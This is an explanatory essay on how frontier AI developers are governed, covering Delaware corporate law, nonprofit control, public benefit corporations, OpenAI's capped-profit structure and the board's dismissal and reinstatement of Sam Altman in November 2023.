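# Corporate Governance of Frontier AI Developers: Deliberate Redesign and Crisis-Driven Reform

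## Corporate forms and two ways of changing them

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who appoints a company's directors, what duties those directors owe and who can overrule them. Most founders take the standard rules, but the founders of several frontier AI developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, wrote their own. OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic's founders gave trustees who own no part of the company the power to elect some of its directors. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies.

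The law behind these arrangements comes mostly from Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

### Who controls an ordinary company

Founders create a company by filing a charter, which fixes its purpose and its types of shares. State law covers what the charter leaves out. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules, shareholders elect directors every year. Each share carries one vote unless the charter sets a different number, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

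Shareholders do not run the business and cannot order the company to build a data centre or withdraw a product. Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts, says people like to think that shareholders own and run the business, "but they do not". Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who manage it. In practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders can remove directors by majority vote, normally without giving a reason.

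Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In an ordinary company, these are the shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

Founders can change this chain of control by creating share classes, each with its own voting and financial rights. Delaware lets a charter reserve the election of particular directors for one class, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power over the board from such a class, as do venture capital firms in a more conventional arrangement. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual startup, in which investors take board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and together often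 hold most of the votes. It cites the venture firm Sequoia, which came to own 60% of the startup NetScaler while the founder ended up with 3%.

A company's charter does not show the power of people who can hurt the company by walking away. Staff can resign, lenders can refuse to renew loans, and suppliers can stop supplying. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers who also hold valuable stakes in the company's future profits. Both groups are unusually hard to replace at AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman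 was back within days, even though the board had the formal right to dismiss him. The order of events is not in doubt, but *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its explanation of why the board gave way is partly speculation.

### Why some AI developers wanted something else

The argument against the ordinary company starts with harm to outsiders. If an AI system gives somebody bad health advice, or helps somebody build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that regulators may know too little about the technology to prevent such harm, so self-restraint inside the company matters more than usual. Yet the prevailing norm in Delaware is that directors should maximise financial returns to shareholders, even when this conflicts with safety.

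The business judgment rule gives a safety-minded board a good deal of room within that norm. The pressure comes largely from the market. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from a mechanism that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described. Suppose a listed company avoids a profitable but harmful activity, and a bidder who would take it up offers shareholders a premium for their shares. Each shareholder might prefer that the company keep avoiding the activity, but each holds a tiny fraction of the votes, knows that one sale will not decide the matter, and sells. Directors who see this coming take up the harmful activity themselves to keep their jobs.

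Competition limits every structure described here, because a charter binds only one company and several are racing. If one developer acts cautiously while its rivals carry on, the world gains little, and the developer may lose staff and investors to them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said in public that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

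Whatever its faults, the ordinary company is very good at raising capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Donors do not give on that scale. The designers of AI companies therefore wanted to raise money from investors without giving them the control that normally comes with it.

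### The charity

A charity, or nonprofit corporation, has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its purposes, and sitting directors usually choose their successors. It may earn a surplus but must put it back into its work rather than pay it out to private individuals. OpenAI's founders at first thought this was the best legal form for building AI free of profit incentives.

A charity's financial weakness is that it has no shares to sell to investors or offer to recruits. Its weak accountability gets less attention. According to *Amoral Drift*, usually only the directors and the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets, may go to court over a breach of the directors' duties. Delaware does not let donors sue. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*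 section, the governing body of a corporation without shares can amend the charter by a majority of its own members, unless the charter also requires the approval of a wider membership. Outsiders will find it hard to take control of such a board, but the board can change course fairly easily, and the attorney general is the main person in a position to object.

### The charity that controls a company

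The obvious compromise is to have a charity control a business. The charity sets up a company and keeps the right to appoint its directors, an arrangement called nonprofit control. The company then sells stakes to investors and grants them to staff. These stakes carry a claim on profits but no vote on who runs the charity. The charity's directors have a duty to its charitable purpose, and investors cannot remove them. OpenAI's capped-profit company of 2019 followed this pattern, with a ceiling on investors' returns and any surplus above it belonging to the nonprofit.

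In Denmark and some other European countries, foundations commonly own ordinary businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein read the research on these firms as mixed but fairly positive, with the firms generally performing about as well as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on whether they do less harm, but it leans toward yes. How far this carries over to AI is uncertain, because AI developers, unlike a mature, profitable brewery, have to go back to investors every few months for tens of billions of dollars.

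Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard take a much more negative view in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduces. They criticize the arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a company raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They count one earlier use of it, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and judge that it hurt investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. One precedent is weak evidence. It is also compatible with the Danish record, because a foundation that owns most of a business gives up mainly its own money when it puts purpose before profit, whereas the guardians at an AI developer give up investors' money. That is harder to keep doing when the developer needs the same investors to fund next year's computers.

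### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders and elected directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors have an added duty to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank the three or provide a formula for balancing them.

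The duty is less strict than it looks. Directors satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the benefit. Unless the charter adds a stricter rule, a disinterested director who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Bad faith and disloyalty are the main kinds of breach for which a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages.

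The reporting duty is light too. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) called Delaware's terms "less onerous" for these reasons.

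Leaving the form takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding shares, meaning all the shares that investors hold, whether or not they vote. Until July 2020, both entering and leaving the form required two-thirds (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The Open Casebook text on charters explains that the board must propose an amendment and shareholders must approve it. A board and a majority holder who agree can therefore drop the public purpose at a single meeting.

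Founders who want a mission lock, any legal device that stops a company from dropping its stated purpose, have to add it themselves. Delaware law gives them two useful tools. They can write a higher voting threshold into the charter, say 85% of the votes, which only an 85% vote can then remove. They can also give powers to a separate class of shares, and a majority of that class must then approve any amendment that would weaken those powers.

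Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must hold, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The dollar figure is the lower of the two once a listed company is worth more than $100 million. At a value of $100 billion, shareholders in a private PBC would need about $2 billion of its shares to sue, but after a listing they would need only $2 million. The latest amendments to Delaware's corporation law, in force since August 1, 2026, left these thresholds unchanged and altered three other sections (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

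A lower threshold helps only if shareholders want to enforce the public purpose, and those who invested for a return have more reason to complain of too much charity than too little. People harmed by the company cannot use this right. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore thought PBC status would be "a fig leaf" for OpenAI. *Amoral Drift* reports that some scholars also consider the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors who weigh other interests. This may understate its value, since a PBC's directors can openly put safety ahead of profit without first explaining how shareholders will eventually gain. But the form does very little to constrain directors who don't want to prioritize safety.

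### Deliberate redesign and crisis-driven reform

Deliberate redesign is a change to a company's structure that its leaders choose to make before a failure forces them to. Crisis-driven reform is a change to a company, an industry or a law in response to a failure, a scandal or a sudden loss of control.

A Delaware bill passed in July 2020 contained both a crisis-driven reform and a deliberate redesign. Delaware's legislators had first given company boards emergency powers after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the bill extended those powers to epidemics and backdated the change to January. It also lowered the shareholder vote required to become or stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC), a change unrelated to the pandemic.

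Many cases mix deliberate redesign with crisis-driven reform. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the rule by which stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall past a set level, because the level was chosen in a calm period. But American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987, so the rule was both a reform after one crisis and a deliberate design for the next. A company's board may have half drafted a new structure when a scandal leads it to rush the change through, and founders may design in calm with a competitor's disaster in mind. Pressure from investors is harder to classify, because a company that cannot raise money on its present terms has not yet failed, but its leaders are not choosing freely either.

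### Four questions

Deliberate redesign and crisis-driven reform overlap, so it helps to ask four questions about each case: what triggered the change, who wrote it, who could undo it, and what happened when someone tested it.

The event that triggers a restructuring often differs from the reason the company announces. A company may present a restructuring as the next step in its mission in the same month that a funding round depends on it, so dates and contract terms are better evidence than press releases. It also matters who writes the new rules, because people who draft rules tend to keep a role for themselves. Rules deserve closer scrutiny when a board designs its own oversight, or a chief executive helps choose the directors they will answer to, than when a regulator or court imposes the terms from outside.

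The formal answer to the third question depends on the vote that the charter requires and who holds the votes. The answer in practice may differ. OpenAI's investors and staff had no vote on the charity's board in 2023, but most of the directors who dismissed Altman had left the board within a week.

Most structures are weakest on testing. A charter can grant the power to appoint directors, block a sale or halt a product for years without anyone learning whether the holders would use it or whether anyone would obey them. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop that nobody has used or tried out as "a claim, not a fact". They prefer a company's admission that it has not yet stopped anything to a description of its process.

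## OpenAI's first structure, 2015–2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted someone other than Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable" and would not exist for anyone's private gain.

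Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure from the start. Three weeks before the announcement, he emailed Altman that a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. Altman was planning a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, plus two outsiders whom the board would elect. Altman also wanted a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published these emails, and most of those quoted below, in response to a lawsuit Musk brought that year. The company chose which ones to release, but several of the most important also appear in the court record.

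### Why donations ran short

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless, and according to OpenAI (2024) he proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The announcement used his figure. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, including about $38 million from Musk. The gap hardly mattered at first because the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the billion in the next few years, as The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) reported.

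That changed in 2017, when the team needed more computing power to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. In June, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used for training, within a month or two. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 for about $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running expenses over the next year. He expected hardware spending to keep growing exponentially and thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

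By November, Brockman's private notes put the need for 2018 at up to $150 million, more than donors gave from 2016 to 2020. In the same notes, Musk complains that he had supplied 70% of the cash, while people named on the website had given nothing. Donations to a charity carry no votes, but supplying so much of the cash gave Musk influence. When the founders' talks went badly that autumn, he withheld his money, and the investor Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries.

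### The dispute over control

In 2017, all four founders were ready to give up OpenAI's purely charitable structure. In July, Brockman recorded Musk's view that the nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. When OpenAI's program beat a top Dota player in August, Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders could not agree on who would run the new company.

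Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold 50–60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as his go-between. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that an early number was 90% (DW). In September 2017, Musk proposed that his investment round carry the right to appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that the board would soon grow to 12 or more. He told the jury that he had meant his majority interest to dilute quickly (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

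Musk's own email gives a reason to doubt that his control would have been diluted quickly. Under his proposal, adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer. With four seats to fill, Musk could have held that veto alone, and diluting his control would have depended partly on his consent.

On September 15, 2017, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation that was meant to become OpenAI. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and he would not fund OpenAI until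 the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. At the trial he said he had not considered this a formal commitment (Courthouse News).

Brockman's notes are the most awkward evidence for OpenAI. In September 2017 he asked himself "what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) puts these lines in the context of the rest of the entry and argues that Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk's conditions, which included two more board seats for Musk and a promise not to quit for some time. That reading fits the entry reasonably well, but the September note is still about money, and Altman and Brockman were reassuring Musk about the nonprofit during the same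 months. The jury in May 2026 found only that Musk had sued too late (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), so it did not decide who misled whom.

Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018, telling them that without billions of dollars a year they had no chance against Google. He kept paying for their office until September 2020.

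### The charter and the company beneath it

Later in 2018, OpenAI published a charter stating, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI expected to need substantial resources and said it would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, with the details agreed case by case (OpenAI).

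The charter was not legally binding on its own. It gained legal weight in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the charter's aims. The subsidiary was a limited partnership, a business run by a general partner, in which limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits.

The board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the structure. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, which in the later version was its wholly owned company OpenAI GP LLC. The general partner ran OpenAI LP, which employed the researchers. Investors and employees were limited partners, and their contracts opened with a large purple box warning that the charter took precedence, even if they lost their entire stake as a result. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation.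 Outside backers had no vote on how management ran the business (Fortune (2025)).

By 2023 OpenAI had added another layer to its structure. OpenAI Global, LLC had replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors. A holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest (TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). The nonprofit still controlled the whole structure.

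### How the profit cap worked

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake's share of the profits reached $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the share reached only $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

A hundredfold return over ten years equals about 58% a year, which very few investments achieve. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported doubts about whether the new OpenAI would differ much from any other AI startup.

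OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, and it did. Microsoft's terms are set out in a January 2026 ruling that let Musk's case go to trial (FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*):

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
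| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The three limits add up to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president projected in a January 2023 memo to its board (GeekWire). The annual increase matters more than the multiples, because a limit that grows by 20% a year doubles in under four years. The longer OpenAI took to pay Microsoft, the less likely the charity was to receive any surplus from that stake.

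An OpenAI witness put the company's overall cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that. If the cap were exactly $250 billion, with no yearly increase, the nonprofit would get nothing from the surplus if OpenAI paid out $200 billion over its life, half the total if it paid out $500 billion, and about 99% if it paid out $30.9 trillion. The $30.9 trillion figure is a value for OpenAI based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. It comes from a passage by the journalist Garrison Lovely, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The cap therefore did little for the public if OpenAI became merely a very successful company, but a great deal if it came to dominate the world economy. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

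### What the board could do, and what it lacked

On paper the nonprofit's directors had more power than most company boards:

- A majority of them could add or remove directors, and no outside body appointed them. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, called the board "answerable only to itself".
- They controlled the company through the general partner, and with it the choice of chief executive.
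- They decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This mattered commercially because Microsoft had become the preferred partner only for technology short of that point (Fortune (2019)). Brockman also said that OpenAI could decline to license any particular technology.
- Only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts, and such directors had to be the majority.
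- According to a text that Altman sent Musk in 2022, the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

The directors had very few resources for using these powers. After creating OpenAI LP, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the charity's intellectual property and all of its employees into it. Staff who could tell the directors whether a model was dangerous now worked for the chief executive, whose performance the directors had to judge. The 2019 announcement includes rules on how directors vote, but no provision for a budget, advisers or a right to independent reports.

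The board had even less hold over Microsoft. In 2016 Microsoft had given OpenAI cheap computing in return for being named as a sponsor. Under the 2019 agreement it would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and would be the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the charity and the company. It also got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not open-source in the meantime. By 2023 Microsoft was both the company's largest investor and its cloud provider, so a board that wanted to slow a product down could not threaten to switch providers. The directors could in theory have ended Microsoft's claim on new technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, but this was no use in an ordinary dispute.

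In 2018, when Altman described his commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI.

### A smaller board

In March 2019 the board had eight members: three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders (Hoffman, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky and Tasha McCauley). By November 2023 Hoffman, Zilis and Karnofsky had left and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, had joined, leaving three employees and three outsiders.

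When the board had eight members, its five outsiders could have dismissed the chief executive alone. After it shrank to six, the three remaining outsiders needed an insider to join them, as one did in November 2023. Hoffman had left earlier that year to avoid conflicts with his own AI startup, Inflection (Fortune (2025)), and Zilis left as Musk prepared to launch xAI. The people who knew enough about AI to oversee OpenAI were also the most likely to have ties to a rival, and the AI boom made this problem worse.

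Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, lists a commitment to a majority-independent board among the old structure's safeguards. In late 2023, the board met that commitment only if an executive counted as independent. Altman wrote in 2022 that he had no equity, so the voting rule would apparently have treated him as free of conflict. But a chief executive without shares still has a personal interest in keeping his job, protecting his reputation and building the company.

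### Which risks the designers foresaw

Judged by its timing, this was a deliberate redesign. No scandal or regulator forced it, and Altman had a draft of the terms by August 2018. But OpenAI was not entirely free to choose, because it had just lost its main donor and could not pay for its computing. Insiders wrote the rules, and three of them sat on the board that the rules put in charge.

OpenAI's leaders planned well for the danger they had just faced, ensuring that no investor could buy control, as Musk had tried to do. The purple box warning to investors also made it hard for anyone to claim later that they had been promised a profit. The leaders thought seriously, too, about what should happen to the money if one company built AGI and earned more than any firm in history. OpenAI (2025) later explained that the capped-profit form had made sense when a single dominant AGI effort seemed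 likely. This is a fair defence of the cap, which would have benefited the public most in that case. It explains less well why the nonprofit's control turned out to be weak, because a board needs information and a choice of suppliers however many rivals the company has.

The designers did not plan for commercial success on the way to AGI. In 2019 they wrote that they were focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the stakes that had helped recruit researchers gave the staff a strong interest in keeping the company growing. In a conflict between the board and the chief executive, OpenAI could lose those employees and its access to Microsoft's computers.

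They also did not make the structure hard to undo from the inside. In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing the aim of open-sourcing its technology with the aim of distributing it. By September, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release and almost two years before the board dismissed him, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure again. One of its objectives was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", to reduce the legal risk a charity runs when its work enriches private parties.

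## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Thursday, November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* identifies them as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The charity's board chose the chief executive, so they had the right to dismiss him. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four were leaving the board.

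### Five days

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Just before noon the next day, she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Microsoft learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court exhibits that GeekWire examined.

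Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had dismissed him and was about to announce it. Altman asked how he could help. The Chinese magazine article *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells the scene from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would be interim chief executive and that it would search for a permanent one. The directors' only stated reason was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work (quoted in Fortune, 2023). They also removed Greg Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers.

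By Saturday investors were campaigning for Altman's return, Fortune reported that evening. Microsoft was also preparing to hire him if he did not return. At 8:25 p.m. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed Microsoft's estimate that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, including the unvested shares it would have to match. That was about $32 million per employee, and almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

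On Sunday, November 19, the directors were still talking to Altman while looking for someone to replace him. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces texts from the trial in which D'Angelo tried that morning to get his colleagues to agree on a "configuration". By 7:05 p.m. Murati was texting Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". The directors wanted a new chief executive that night, but not Murati, because she had been working to bring Altman back. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a statement that day they said Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which was hardly more specific than Friday's announcement.

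Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Around midnight Altman suggested to Murati that the staff draw up a petition in which everyone threatened to quit and follow him. Staff were already preparing a letter, so the idea did not start with him, but the revolt was less spontaneous than it looked from outside.

At 1:16 a.m. on Monday, Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would give every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay, and he did so that morning. She and her colleagues left the promise about pay out of the public letter and shared it privately. By about 4 a.m., nearly 500 people had signed the letter, including Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier. Murati's name came first. The signatories wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", and they threatened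 to leave for Microsoft.

Reports of the final number of signatures differ. Field gives more than 750, while 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees. Either way, more than 90% of employees signed.

The staff had a good deal of money at stake. Outside investors had been about to buy employees' shares, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that during the crisis they were pulling out of such purchases and considering writing OpenAI's equity down to zero. After Altman returned, a sale to the venture firm Thrive Capital went ahead. It closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

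The remaining directors also looked for a solution that did not involve Altman. They met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Sutskever testified he was "not excited" about the merger.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman was negotiating who would sit on a new board and checking names with Microsoft. According to GeekWire, a version of the text thread that the court released in 2026 shows Scott giving a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Smith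 thought Summers "too risky". Altman also disliked the arrangement but wanted to save the company. At 9:33 p.m., Murati texted Scott that the two sides had a deal.

Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. The next day, Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman had also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

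### What the directors had against him

The directors gave a fuller account over the next two and a half years, much of it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that no single incident had led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The effort began with Sutskever, who had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

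Most of the specific complaints concern things the board did not know or was wrong about. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes two more incidents from the months around that launch. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

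Altman responded to some of these criticisms. He said ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. He also said he did not profit from the fund. Either lapse might have been carelessness in a fast-growing company. The GPT-4 approvals are harder to dismiss, because a director who believes a committee has cleared a product has no reason to ask about it again.

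According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley told the court that OpenAI's nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them. The directors had no staff of their own who could check it. Their job was to protect humanity, and they had no measure of that comparable to the profits that shareholders and analysts can look at in an ordinary company.

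Murati gave the directors much of their material but also led the effort to reinstate Altman, and her position is the hardest of any witness's to determine. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She also described her concerns as "completely management related".

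Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading people, Altman disagreed with them, according to The Mendocino Voice. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little to justify it (Quartz, 2026). The record supports the latter claim, and Nadella also testified that nobody had ever given him a specific explanation beyond the announcement.

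Scott gave yet another account in an email on the Sunday morning, telling colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". The email's opening appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). According to *Why Sam Altman was fired*, the rest describes fights over computing resources and a board out of its depth. Rivalry could well explain why Sutskever spent a year collecting evidence, but not why the three outsiders voted with him, since none of them had a research team competing for chips.

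The testimony warrants some caution because Musk's side called these witnesses to help win a case, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever wrote his document before the dismissal, and Murati had put her complaints about Altman's management in writing in September 2022. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted the jury's verdict, which did not settle who was right about Altman's honesty.

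### The law firm's review

On December 8, 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the November 17 announcement had accurately described the old board's decision and reasons. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust with Altman, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to customers and investors. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that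 they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last phrase falls well short of clearing Altman, because almost nothing a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss them. The published summary does not answer the more useful question of whether the directors who dismissed Altman had good reason to stop trusting him. The new board, whose members Altman had helped to choose, commissioned the review and decided what to publish. However, several of the findings favour the directors who dismissed him, which makes the summary more believable than if it had simply vindicated him.

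The finding about safety is compatible with the GPT-4 complaint, because the directors could have thought the product safe enough and still objected that Altman had misreported who had approved it. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Shear had also denied at the time that safety was behind the dismissal. Toner and McCauley answered the review with a joint statement, saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (*OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, Techlife News, 2024).

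### Why the decision did not hold

After Altman and Brockman left the board, it had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority when Sutskever changed his mind. Nobody else had the legal power to remove them. They could have kept Shear in office for as long as they liked, but nearly all the employees had threatened to leave.

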